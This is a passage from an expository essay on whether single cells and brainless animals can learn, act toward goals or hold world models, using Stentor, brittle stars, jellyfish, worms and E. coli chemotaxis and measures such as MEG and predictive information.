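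The cells' recovery also depended on how often they had been tapped. After an hour's rest, their initial response was back to 70 percent of its original level if the taps had come every minute, 47 percent if every two minutes, and 33 percent if every three. If the memory were a single record that faded at a fixed rate, the cells tapped every minute should have recovered least, because rapid taps would build up more of it. The pattern makes sense if the cell's memory is somehow matched to the rhythm of the disturbance. An hour of quiet amounts to sixty missing taps at one-minute intervals and twenty at three-minute intervals, so it is better evidence that the disturbance has ended when the taps had come every minute. This behaviour would be useful in a pond, though nothing shows that it evolved for this reason.

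Animals usually need to make new protein to form lasting memories. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Stentor* cells habituated faster when protein production was blocked with two drugs. The cell evidently doesn't need new proteins to remember taps, and probably alters ones it already has.

According to UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026), the work points to calcium signalling and to chemical tags on proteins, which may change the receptors the cell uses to sense touch. Neurons similarly use an enzyme called CaMKII to adjust the sensitivity of receptors on their surface. Changes to the receptors might explain the effect of the drugs. If taps disable some receptors and the cell normally replaces them, a cell that cannot make replacements would stop responding sooner.

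*Stentor* cells also pass their habituation to their daughters when they divide. This complicates the earlier test, which separates inherited responses from learned ones by whether an individual responds without any experience of its own. A daughter cell may ignore taps even though it has never been tapped and no gene has changed. Presumably it receives some of its mother's altered proteins, much as yeast cells inherit enzymes for digesting galactose.

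Habituation may not require genes to switch on or off. Rajan and colleagues cite work finding that another ciliate, *Spirostomum*, can habituate without its nucleus.

### A weak tap before a strong one

Habituation involves only one kind of stimulus. In a 2026 preprint, Samuel Gershman and colleagues at Harvard tested whether *Stentor* could link two. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes the experiment. The researchers put a few dozen cells in dishes and let them settle for several hours. A device then gave each dish a weak tap, which normally makes few cells contract, and one second later a strong tap. It repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about how long a contracted cell takes to extend again.

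After about ten pairs of taps, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, before the strong one arrived. This response faded as the pairs continued. Gershman told Refractor the result suggests that "individual cells can implement non-trivial learning algorithms".

If the cells did learn the association, this is a clear case of learned anticipation. Contracting at a weak tap interrupts feeding and helps only if a stronger disturbance follows. The cue also comes first, unlike Gelber's wire.

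However, sensitisation followed by habituation would look much the same. The first strong taps could make the cells more responsive to any tap, including weak ones, and after enough repetitions habituation would weaken their responses. Animals often show this rise and fall when one strong stimulus is repeated alone. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to give other cells the same weak and strong taps, but not in pairs, and Refractor mentions no such group.

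The control is also difficult to run. At one pair every 45 seconds, an unpaired weak tap would reach a cell that is still contracted from the last strong tap and cannot respond. Each cycle would need to last at least 90 seconds for both paired and unpaired cells, because the interval between taps also affects habituation.

Using too few cells is another concern, because each cell's response is so variable. The Harvard study of habituation, which Gershman's funding supported, found that reproducible measurements needed several hundred cells. A few dozen may be enough to reveal a large effect, but not the shape of the curve. Since single cells can switch abruptly, a gradual rise in the average could come from a few cells changing completely or from all of them changing a little.

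The fading also needs an explanation, because conditioned animals usually keep responding while the pairings continue. The cells may have habituated to the strong tap, so that the weak tap no longer preceded anything worth avoiding. If so, responses to the strong tap should have declined first, or at about the same time.

### Chemical circuits that could learn

Chemistry does not seem to prevent single cells from learning associations. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including those of a neural network. The question is how complicated a circuit would have to be, and a simple one can do a surprising amount.

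Let u be the level of a molecule that the cue produces, and s the effect of the unconditioned stimulus. Let p be the level of a protein that triggers the response. Finally, let w be a long-lasting protein that allows the cue to raise p. Then

p = s + wu

dw/dt = kup − δw,

where k sets how fast w builds up and δ how fast it breaks down. Before training, w is zero and the cue has no effect. When the cue and the stimulus occur together, u and p are both high, so w accumulates. The cue can then trigger the response alone.

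The same equations show what such a circuit would do badly. Suppose the cue keeps arriving after training but the stimulus never does. Then s = 0, p = wu, and

dw/dt = (ku² − δ)w.

If ku² is greater than δ, the memory keeps growing even though nothing ever follows the cue. If ku² is smaller than δ, the memory fades, but more slowly than the rate δ at which it decays without the cue. Animals normally show the opposite pattern, losing their response to a cue faster when it repeatedly appears with nothing after it than when it doesn't appear at all.

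The circuit also responds to coincidences rather than to ΔP. Chance pairings would still build up w, so a cell that worked this way could learn something even from a random schedule. Hennessey's control cells met occasional chance pairings and did not learn. Those pairings may have been too rare to matter, or a real cell may contain something better than this circuit. Testing extinction and several values of ΔP would help to decide between these explanations, and would reveal more than another demonstration that cells can be conditioned.

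Researchers have made more progress with habituation. Marshall, in *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, describes a model of *Stentor* in which processes run at very different speeds, and which suggested new experiments with sequences of strong and weak taps. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation, for sensitisation, and for the advantage of spaced over closely packed training. Such models help researchers work out what to look for, but people sometimes mistake them for findings about cells. For example, Pesheva, in *How Cells Habituate*, introduces a 2024 study as showing that single-celled organisms habituate, although the study was of model circuits.

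We still don't know where a real cell would store an association. Gershman and colleagues discuss several candidates, including methyl groups attached to DNA. These can survive DNA replication, so the memory could outlast cell division. Another candidate is a protein that competing enzymes constantly modify and restore. Its overall state could last long after any individual molecule had broken down. Ciliates have many of the proteins that animals use in memory, such as calmodulin and calcineurin. But cells use these proteins for many other purposes, so having them is weak evidence of learning.

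### Animals without a brain

The evidence for association is better in animals with simple nervous systems. In 2023, Botton-Amiot and colleagues reported training the sea anemone *Nematostella* by pairing light with an electric shock. The trained anemones responded to the light alone, but control animals did not.

Julia Notar, then a doctoral student at Duke University, studied 16 brittle stars, relatives of starfish that also lack a brain. The animals usually hid behind their tank filters except at feeding time. Every day, at varying times, she turned off the lights for 30 minutes. She fed eight of the animals during the darkness and the other eight a few hours after the lights came back on.

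After two weeks, the brittle stars that ate in the dark began crawling around soon after the lights went out, before any food arrived, while the others mostly stayed hidden. Both groups had the same periods of darkness and regular meals, so neither darkness nor food alone can explain the difference. The timing varied, so the cue cannot have been a daily clock. Leftover food would not explain why the animals came out when the lights went off.

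The second group never had food in the dark, so those animals could have learned that darkness meant no food, which would exaggerate the difference. But they were shy to begin with, so they could not have become much shyer. The animals that ate in the dark kept coming out even when Notar fed them later in the dark period, and for some time after she moved their meals back into the light.

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* learns from collisions. It hunts among mangrove roots and can damage its body by swimming too close to them. Bielecki and colleagues placed the jellyfish in a round tank with stripes on the wall to imitate roots. The animals easily avoided high-contrast black stripes, but they often hit the wall when the stripes were grey, because grey stripes looked farther away. After a while, they began to turn away from the grey stripes before hitting the wall.

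Swimming in the tank might have changed the animals' vision or their swimming without linking the two. To check, the researchers removed the structures that carry the eyes and showed these isolated structures moving grey bars. The bars alone produced no signal to turn at first, but they did after training in which weak electrical pulses, imitating a collision, accompanied them. This is good evidence that the pairing mattered, and it locates the learning in a small cluster of neurons.

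### Worms with a brain

*C. elegans* can associate food, or its absence, with salt, temperature and several odours. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment in which worms went through a T-shaped maze for five trials with food in one arm, then five more with no food. In the later trials, they tended to choose the arm that had held the food.

As with Gelber's wire, a trace of food could have remained. Mutant worms with a defect in the gene *cat-2* make little dopamine, a chemical that neurons use as a signal. They behaved normally while the food was there, but chose the correct arm significantly less often once it was gone. If normal worms were only following traces of food, these mutants should have followed them too. This is not quite conclusive, because following faint traces may require a sharper sense of smell than finding a pile of food. Mutants without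 the dopamine receptor DOP-3 did badly both at finding food at first and at remembering it, so their results are weaker evidence about memory.

Odour learning gives clearer evidence about dopamine. Worms are normally attracted to the smell of isoamyl alcohol, but less so after smelling it without food. This change is much smaller in *cat-2* mutants, and adding dopamine restores it, so the missing dopamine must be responsible. Showing that the worms associated the smell with hunger would also require control groups exposed only to the smell or only to hunger, since either experience could change how attractive the odour is.

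Having more neurons does not necessarily make an animal's learning easier to demonstrate, as research on flatworms shows. Psychologists trained flatworms with light and shock in the mid-twentieth century. McConnell reported that the worms kept their memories while regrowing their bodies and acquired memories by eating trained worms, but careful attempts to repeat such transfers failed.

*Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) reports attempts to reproduce the basic conditioning result. The researchers tried historical and modern versions of the light-and-shock method on two species and could not condition either. Suspecting that the stimuli were unnatural, they also tried ultraviolet light, which flatworms sense all over their bodies. In one test, they shone dim ultraviolet light before shocking 18 worms of the species that earlier psychologists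 had used. Over five blocks of training, responses to the light changed by an average of −0.07 per block (95 percent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.08). Even at the top of that range, a worm would have gained only about a third of a response from the first block to the last.

A failure like this cannot prove that flatworms don't learn. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that the organism *Stentor roeseli* responds to repeated irritation in a series of ways, first bending away and eventually detaching and leaving. Researchers failed to reproduce this in 1967 because they used a different species, and many experts dismissed Jennings's report. A 2019 study used *S. roeseli* and confirmed it. The flatworm researchers avoided that mistake, which makes their result harder to dismiss, but flatworms might still learn with a different cue or a different danger.

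### What nerve cells seem to add

The clearest difference is in how many cues an organism can learn to associate. *C. elegans* can learn new responses to many smells, tastes and temperatures, whereas each claim about a ciliate or an amoeba involves one or two cues. This could partly reflect how little anyone has tried. Still, changing the response to one cue without affecting the others would be hard in a cell with only a few kinds of receptor, all acting on the same chemistry, and easier in an animal with separate neurons.

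Nerve cells may also allow longer delays. The two taps in the *Stentor* experiment were one second apart, while brittle stars learned to expect food that could arrive many minutes after the lights went out. But the darkness lasted until the food came, so the brittle stars did not need to remember a cue that had ended. Timing may not require a network of neurons. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that when mammals learn to blink just before a puff of air, a single type of neuron in the cerebellum stores the interval by itself.

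Of the kinds of learning reported in single cells, learning from the outcome of an action has the weakest evidence. In 1940, a researcher found that *Paramecium* became faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards, apparently because the cells had learned which movement got them out. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood tried a similar experiment with *Stentor* but put the exit at the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more often, although this did not help them escape.

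The jellyfish did better, since it changed the movement that kept it from hitting the wall. The case of the worm in the maze is less clear, because the worm might have learned that one place smells of food without learning anything about turning left or right. Even the jellyfish might have acquired a habit of turning at grey stripes. Psychologists therefore use a further test, in which they change the value of an outcome to find out whether the animal acts for the sake of it.

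## What counts as goal-directedness, tested on a bacterium

A demanding test of whether an animal acts for a goal is to change the value of an outcome and see whether the animal's behaviour changes accordingly. No bacterium is known to pass this test. By looser standards, even a thermostat has a goal. Philosophers and scientists have argued since the 1940s about where goal-directedness begins, and they often use the way *E. coli* swims towards food as a test case.

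### How *E. coli* finds food

Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis. It works in four steps:

1. The cell swims by rotating several long filaments. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell in a fairly straight line for about a second. This is a *run*.
2. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart. The cell *tumbles* on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction.
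3. Attractive chemicals bind to receptors on the cell's surface. This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active. The enzyme normally puts phosphate on a small protein, CheY, which then makes the motors turn clockwise. More attractant therefore means fewer tumbles and longer runs.
4. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors, which brings tumbling back to its usual rate even if the attractant is still there. The methyl groups thus keep a record of the recent concentration, and the receptors respond to the difference between that and the present one.

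The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the concentration of attractant is almost the same at both ends. The cell therefore compares concentrations over time. Segall, Block and Berg found in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) that it compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before. Step 4 is an example of what engineers call integral feedback. The cell spends longer on runs that happen to take it towards more attractant, but it never picks a direction.

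Three other cases help distinguish the rival accounts of goal-directedness: a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat that controls a heater, and *E. coli* switching on its maltose genes when it meets lactose, which it usually encounters before maltose in the gut.

| Behaviour is goal-directed if… | Ball | Thermostat | Chemotaxis | Early maltose genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it returns to its course and works from many starting points | Yes, without an extra rule | Yes | Yes, weakly | No |
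| treating the system as having goals helps to predict it | No | Barely | Yes | Barely |
| it helps to maintain the system that produces it | No | No | Yes | Yes, if maltose comes soon enough |
| it depends on knowing its outcome and wanting it | No | No | No | No |
| it would change if its effects changed | No | Only together with its designer | Only together with its lineage | Only together with its lineage |

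### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel and other mid-twentieth-century philosophers looked for goal-directedness in patterns of behaviour. A homing torpedo returns to its course after a distraction (*persistence*) and can find the ship from many starting points (*plasticity*). Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both ideas into measurements. If a system makes N moves and G of them bring it closer to the goal, its persistence is

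P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R),

where R is the share of good moves that a randomly moving system would make. P is 0 for random movement and 1 for a system that never moves the wrong way. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and divide 1 by the slope. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1.

They applied the first measure to recordings of *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractant rose steadily towards one end. Along most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04. Since R is one half here, about 52 percent of the half-second moves went up the gradient and 48 percent down.

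Such a small bias takes time to matter. If the moves were independent steps of equal length, a cell would gain an average of 4 steps over 100 moves, while chance would scatter the cells by about 10 steps either way. The average gain would equal the scatter after 625 moves, or about five minutes.

A ball can easily score higher on persistence. In a bowl of thick syrup, it rolls to the bottom without overshooting, so every move brings it closer and its persistence is 1. In a dry, slippery bowl, it rolls back and forth, and its persistence is close to 0. The difference is due to friction, so the higher score is not evidence of purpose.

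Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another and correct its course. Lee and McShea don't try to exclude it. Their measures compare systems already accepted as goal-directed, without setting a score above which a system has a goal. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) proposes that all seemingly goal-directed systems consist of something that moves within a larger structure that directs it, as a chemical gradient directs a bacterium. The proposal covers thermostats, human goal seeking and evolution. But a bowl also directs the ball moving within it, so the proposal doesn't obviously exclude the ball.

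The thermostat does well if "movement" includes changes in the house's temperature. The early maltose response does badly because nothing about maltose guides it. If maltose is late or never comes, the cell cannot correct the response. If an experimenter destroyed some of the maltose protein, the amount would recover, but so would the amount of any protein a cell makes at a steady rate.

### The intentional stance

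Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, which Ball (2023) explains in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are useful, then for Dennett the system has goals in the only sense that matters. Dung uses this standard for a minimal kind of goal-directedness in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A bacterium meets it because it reliably avoids harmful conditions. A pocket calculator fails it because it doesn't continually seek out or maintain any state.

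Physics already predicts everything the ball does. Saying that the thermostat "wants the room at 20 °C" works, but it is hardly an improvement on saying that it "turns the heater on below 20 °C".

Chemotaxis is a better case. If you assume that *E. coli* wants to reach more attractant, you can predict where a population will gather in gradients of many shapes without knowing anything about its proteins. You would sometimes be wrong if you assumed that it wants food, because the cells in Lee and McShea's recordings swam towards MeAsp, an attractant they cannot digest.

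The stance is less useful for the maltose response. "It expects maltose" correctly predicts that the maltose genes turn on early, but a rational agent would stop preparing if maltose failed to follow lactose enough times, and an individual cell shows no sign of doing so. The rule "lactose partly switches on the maltose genes" predicts more with fewer assumptions.

Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) gives an example of how talk of beliefs and desires can mislead. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the route before they set off. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. A researcher satisfied with "the spider planned a route" would have missed this rule.

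### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. You start with a guess at the goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a score. For every level of success at U, you then find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of models of how an agent with that goal would behave, from hopeless to perfect, with no other assumptions built in. MEG is the accuracy of the model that best predicts the real behaviour, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

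MEG = max over m of E[Σ (ln m(D | O) − ln(1/n))].

Here m is one of the model policies, D is what the system does when it observes O, and n is the number of options it has. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

Take their example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model policies go towards the cheese with probability

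e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how competent the mouse is. This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, and that model predicts the mouse best. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for tossing a coin. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The same calculation works for *E. coli* if we treat each half-second move as a choice between up and down the gradient. With 52 percent of moves going up, MEG is about 0.0008 per move. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On that reading, almost 900 moves, or about seven minutes of swimming, provide as much evidence as one choice by the perfect mouse. The comparison is rough because the cell controls when it tumbles but not which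 way it goes.

A thermostat that always switches the heater the right way scores 0.69 per decision. The ball in syrup would get the same score if rolling downhill counted as a decision, and the formula allows it to count.

MEG gives a high score for reliably failing at a goal as well as for succeeding, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The same is true of a cell that always switches on its maltose genes when it meets lactose, if U is growth. The cell always makes the better choice if maltose always follows and the worse choice if maltose never follows, but it scores 0.69 in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving failures a minus sign. The score would then change from 0.69 to −0.69 if maltose stopped following lactose, even though the cell itself had not changed. A MEG score therefore describes a system together with its environment.

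### Fitting a goal to anything

A stone behaves as it would if its goal were to stay where it is. You can invent a goal that any behaviour serves perfectly, so calling something goal-directed can seem uninformative.

MacDermott and colleagues accept that this is a problem for every measure of this kind. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum MEG for the goal of behaving that way. They say this is why measuring a language model's goals over the text it writes would not be very informative. To avoid the problem, they allow only goals about the state of the world, not about the system's own actions. *E. coli* can then have the goal of reaching a high concentration, but not the goal of running and tumbling as it does.

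This removes the silliest goals but leaves many wrong ones. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to four, the perfect policy's MEG for the real goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36.

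Another answer is to penalise complicated goals. Laurent Orseau and colleagues did this by asking how far a goal lets you compress the description of a system's behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a system with only a few possible behaviours has nothing to compress. They also point out that a rock can achieve a simple goal, such as blocking a pipe, just by happening to be the right size.

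Changing the circumstances to see which goal still fits helps more. In nature, *E. coli* usually finds attractants and food together, so its behaviour fits both goals. MeAsp is an attractant but not food, and the cell still follows it. Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down through the day, and experiments with artificial lights show that they are keeping the light around them constant. They benefit from something else that varies with light, probably safety from predators.

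Okasha doubts that behaviour can ever settle whether something is goal-directed. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so its goal can't simply be whatever it reaches. He thinks the most promising common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. For example, a system might compare the goal with the actual state and act to reduce the difference. A thermostat fits this description well because it has a setting. Chemotaxis fits it less well, because the methyl groups on the receptors record where the cell has been, and nothing in the steps above records a concentration to aim for. Okasha concludes that if the usual examples share no such inner feature, they may have little in common except that they remind us of ourselves.

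### Goals that come from staying alive

On the organisational account, a system has goals because it has to keep itself going. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. It must be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings, rather than only being acted on by them. And it must regulate those interactions according to a norm that comes from its own need to survive.

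The thermostat fails this test because a warm room doesn't help the thermostat continue to exist, and the ball fails too. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself out of what it takes in, so it needs to find food, and chemotaxis usually helps. When it swims towards MeAsp, which it can't use as food, it makes a mistake by its own standard. *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to the state of the cell's respiration, so its movements depend partly on how well it is doing.

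In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama develop the account for animals that sense and move. They want to explain how behaviour can go wrong without appealing to past natural selection.

The maltose response is hard to reconcile with that ambition. When lactose arrives, making maltose proteins uses resources and does nothing to maintain the cell. The proteins help only when maltose arrives, about three hours later in the gut. In a rich medium, a cell would divide at least four times in three hours, so the cells that benefit may be descendants of the cell that made the proteins. You can still say that the response maintains something, but it seems to be maintaining a lineage.

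Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, suggests that bacteria are agents because they respond to *affordances*, features of their surroundings that help or hinder what they are doing, and that this takes no thought. In his view, people wrongly assume that agency requires thought, so they either call bacteria mere machines or credit them with full cognition. He considers bacteria too adaptable for the first description and not flexible enough for the second.

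*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* presents an argument against this position. You can describe a response to affordances as a rule that connects each set of cues to a behaviour. If natural selection produced the rule, it determined in advance what the organism would do, and the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. According to the paper, an organism has agency only in situations where its inherited rules leave the choice open.

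Denying that an organism has goals because selection produced them seems too strict, since selection also shaped hunger and thirst in humans. But Fulda's position depends on the range of a bacterium's behavior. It fits *E. coli*'s swimming, which adjusts to gradients in any direction and to many chemicals, whereas a single fixed link from lactose to the maltose genes is much more like the lawnmower.

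### Wanting the outcome

Heyes and Dickinson (1990), in *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, set a much stricter standard. They count an animal's action as goal-directed only if it depends on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring about that outcome. Experimenters can test for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome, and for the belief by changing whether the action produces it.

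The classic experiment on desire is by Adams and Dickinson (1981). They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then took the lever away and made some rats ill after eating the food they had earned, and others ill after eating the free food. When they returned the lever, it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed it less than the rats that had come to dislike the free food.

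Leaving out the food in the last stage was essential, because otherwise the rats could simply have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Since they had never experienced the lever and the disgusting food together, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. A habit is only a tendency to press the lever on seeing it, so spoiling the food would not have weakened a habit. Adams later found that rats given much longer training kept pressing even after the food had lost its value, so the same movement can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit.

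Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught crickets to associate a smell with water. After brief training, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer responded to the smell. After extended training, they responded whether they were thirsty or not. This resembles the pattern in rats, and it suggests that the briefly trained crickets' response depended on the current value of water. But the training was Pavlovian. The water came with the smell whatever the crickets did, so the experiment can't show that they knew what their own actions would achieve.

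*E. coli* doesn't learn chemotaxis, so the rat experiment has no exact equivalent. The closest is swimming towards MeAsp, an attractant *E. coli* can't metabolise. Here the bacterium behaves like the overtrained rat, which keeps responding after the reward has lost its value. The maltose response also continues when no maltose comes. A thermostat and a ball have nothing that could count as wanting.

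Okasha thinks the belief requirement is too strict, because an animal might act on simple beliefs and desires without being able to learn which of its actions cause what. He prefers to ask whether behaviour is so flexible that it can't be explained without beliefs and desires, although he admits this is vaguer. More animals would meet this looser standard, but bacteria still would not.

### If the action had different effects

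Kenton and colleagues keep the idea that an agent acts because of what its actions bring about, but they remove the psychology. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock in the pipe isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right nine times out of ten and on its left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it aims 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way the rest of the time. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time, aiming right succeeds only 30 percent of the time and aiming left succeeds 70 percent of the time. A mouse that learns this from repeated trials and starts to aim left is an agent.

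Some animals do surprisingly badly at such tests. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food bowl moved away twice as fast as they approached it and came towards them if they walked away, but the chicks kept chasing it.

A thermostat doesn't adapt either. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still switch the device on when the room is cold. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, because these stop adapting when training ends.

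The same test for *E. coli* would use a device that lowers the concentration of attractant whenever the cell runs and raises it whenever the cell tumbles. The cell would then do best to tumble all the time, but it would have no way to discover this, and its rule would stay the same.

The verdict depends on how you describe the behaviour. If you ignore single runs and record only which way the cell drifts over ten minutes, reversing the gradient reverses the drift, and the cell seems to have adapted. MacDermott and colleagues make the general criticism that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label parts of the system as "mechanisms", and that the same system can contain an agent under one labelling and none under another. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables.

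The finer description seems better here, because the coarser one would also count the ball as goal-directed, since it rolls somewhere else if you tilt the bowl. No similar redescription makes the maltose response count as goal-directed, because over any stretch of a cell's life the response is the same whether or not maltose follows.

### The cell or the lineage

If a thermostat counts as an agent only when its designers are included in the system, a bacterium counts only when natural selection is included. The best evidence comes from the early maltose response in *E. coli*, which three lines largely lost when maltose stopped following lactose. In the causal account's terms, the policy changed when the effects of the action changed, but the lineage adapted rather than the individual bacterium.

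Whether the lineages adapted in the required sense depends on why they lost the response. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't switch between policies that serve them equally well. If the unneeded response was harmless, losing it would be such a switch. If it slowed growth, as seems more likely, the lineages did adapt in the required sense.

The causal account doesn't require foresight, so biologists needn't object that it brings back the idea that evolution aims at something, which Darwin's theory got rid of. The mouse can learn about the ice through repeated trials, and selection also works through repeated trials, in which cells with a less useful policy leave fewer descendants. A more serious difficulty is that a population has no single policy to revise. Some cells respond to lactose and others don't, and the population "adapts" when one kind outgrows the other.

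Even if the lineage is an agent, its goal is reproduction rather than readiness for maltose. It changes in whatever way increases reproduction, given the mutations that arise. In the attempt to make *E. coli* treat maltose as a warning of heat, the lines instead became permanently more resistant to heat. The cell's wiring makes it ready for maltose, but selection maintains that readiness only while it helps the lineage reproduce. So on the causal account, the cell has a fixed policy and the lineage pursues reproduction, but neither is an agent trying to be ready for maltose.

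### Does anticipation need a goal, or a goal anticipation?

Taken literally, the definition of anticipation covers chemotaxis. A rising concentration is a cue, and continuing the run helps the bacterium only because there is more attractant ahead. Chemotaxis differs from the earlier cases because the bacterium reaches better conditions by swimming to them, whereas maltose arrives in the gut whatever the cell does. Without this distinction, almost any action with a delayed benefit would count as anticipation.

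With that restriction, anticipation isn't necessary for goal-directedness on any of the five accounts. The thermostat only reacts, but it has persistence and plasticity, and Dennett's stance applies to it at least weakly. A cell that makes lactose transporters when lactose arrives maintains itself without preparing for anything later. On the causal account, a system can adapt to the effects of its actions after they happen. The rat at the lever needs to know what pressing does, but it doesn't need a cue for an event that would happen anyway.

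Anticipation isn't sufficient for goal-directedness either. A timer that turns on the heating at six, an hour before the household gets up, prepares for a later event. But it doesn't correct itself if the family is away, doesn't maintain itself, and wouldn't change its schedule if the heater began to cool the house. You can predict its behavior just by knowing that it comes on at six.

For living things, the answer is closer to yes on two of the accounts. An organism that prepares for something that will affect its survival is usually doing what the organisational account requires. And if anticipation evolved by selection because preparing helped organisms survive and reproduce, then their lineage adapted to the effects of preparing.

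On the psychological account, even learned anticipation isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed. In 1965, Fred Sheffield trained dogs with a tone followed by food, but withheld the food whenever a dog salivated at the tone. The dogs kept salivating, even though they lost food by doing so. They had learned that the tone predicted food, but they couldn't use the fact that salivating prevented it. For Heyes and Dickinson, behaviour is goal-directed only if it depends on knowledge of what the behaviour leads to.

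## What counts as a world model, tested on a cell

Sheffield's dogs could predict food but could not use the effects of their own behaviour, so they had a model of their situation in one sense but not in another. AI researchers use "world model" loosely too. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists meanings ranging from video generators and learned simulators to policies. Zhu also distinguishes models that only predict what comes next from models that predict how the environment will respond to an action.

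When someone says that a cell has a model of its world, they could be making any of three claims:

- **The cell carries information about the future.** Knowing the cell's state helps an observer predict what will happen around it.
- **The cell mirrors something outside.** Some part of the cell changes over time in the same way as some part of its environment.
- **The cell can predict the effects of actions.** Its internal structure contains enough to work out what would follow if it did one thing, and what would follow if it did another.

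Planning needs a model that supports the last claim, and this is what "world model" means below.

### Information about the future

Information, measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Predictive information* is the information that a cell's present state x carries about a later state y of its environment:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

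Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell spends half its time in a "warm" state, and that oxygen soon falls after 66 percent of warm periods and 10 percent of cool ones. An observer who doesn't know the cell's state would put the chance of a fall at 38 percent, which leaves 0.96 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the state reduces the average uncertainty to 0.70 bits, so the cell carries 0.26 bits of predictive information about oxygen.

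The same cell would carry no predictive information in a place where oxygen fell equally often after warm and cool periods. Predictive information therefore depends on both the cell and its environment. It is also common, since even a stone that is still warm at dusk carries some information about the temperature of the night air.

A cell needs protein to gather predictive information, and Tjalma and colleagues work out how much in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (2023). A cell can only learn about the future from signals it has already received, so the information it has extracted from the past limits how well it can predict. For a given amount of protein, the best design generally falls short of this limit and stores some detail about the past that is useless for prediction. This is because averaging the signal over a longer time gives the cell more information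 about the past from the same proteins. Each bit is then less useful for prediction, but the cell can still end up with more predictive information in total.

Chemotaxis involves a similar compromise, because the cell must measure how fast the concentration of attractant is changing. Comparing concentrations over a longer interval makes the estimate more reliable but less current. Tjalma and colleagues conclude that *E. coli*'s system is optimal for predicting changes in concentration in shallow gradients.

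"Optimal" here means optimal for a cell with limited resources. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* uses measurements of enzyme activity in single cells to compare the bacterium's sensing with the physical limit. The cells captured far less information than the arrival of attractant molecules at their surface could provide. Both results can be true, but the claim of optimality depends on how well it accounts for the cell's resource constraints.

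*A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* estimates that information flows at only about 0.01 bits per second during chemotaxis, so the cell needs about 100 seconds to gain one bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no answer. *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation* calculates that responding to a sudden change in attractant takes only about a tenth of the energy needed to keep the sensing system running over the same period.

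### Mirroring a disturbance

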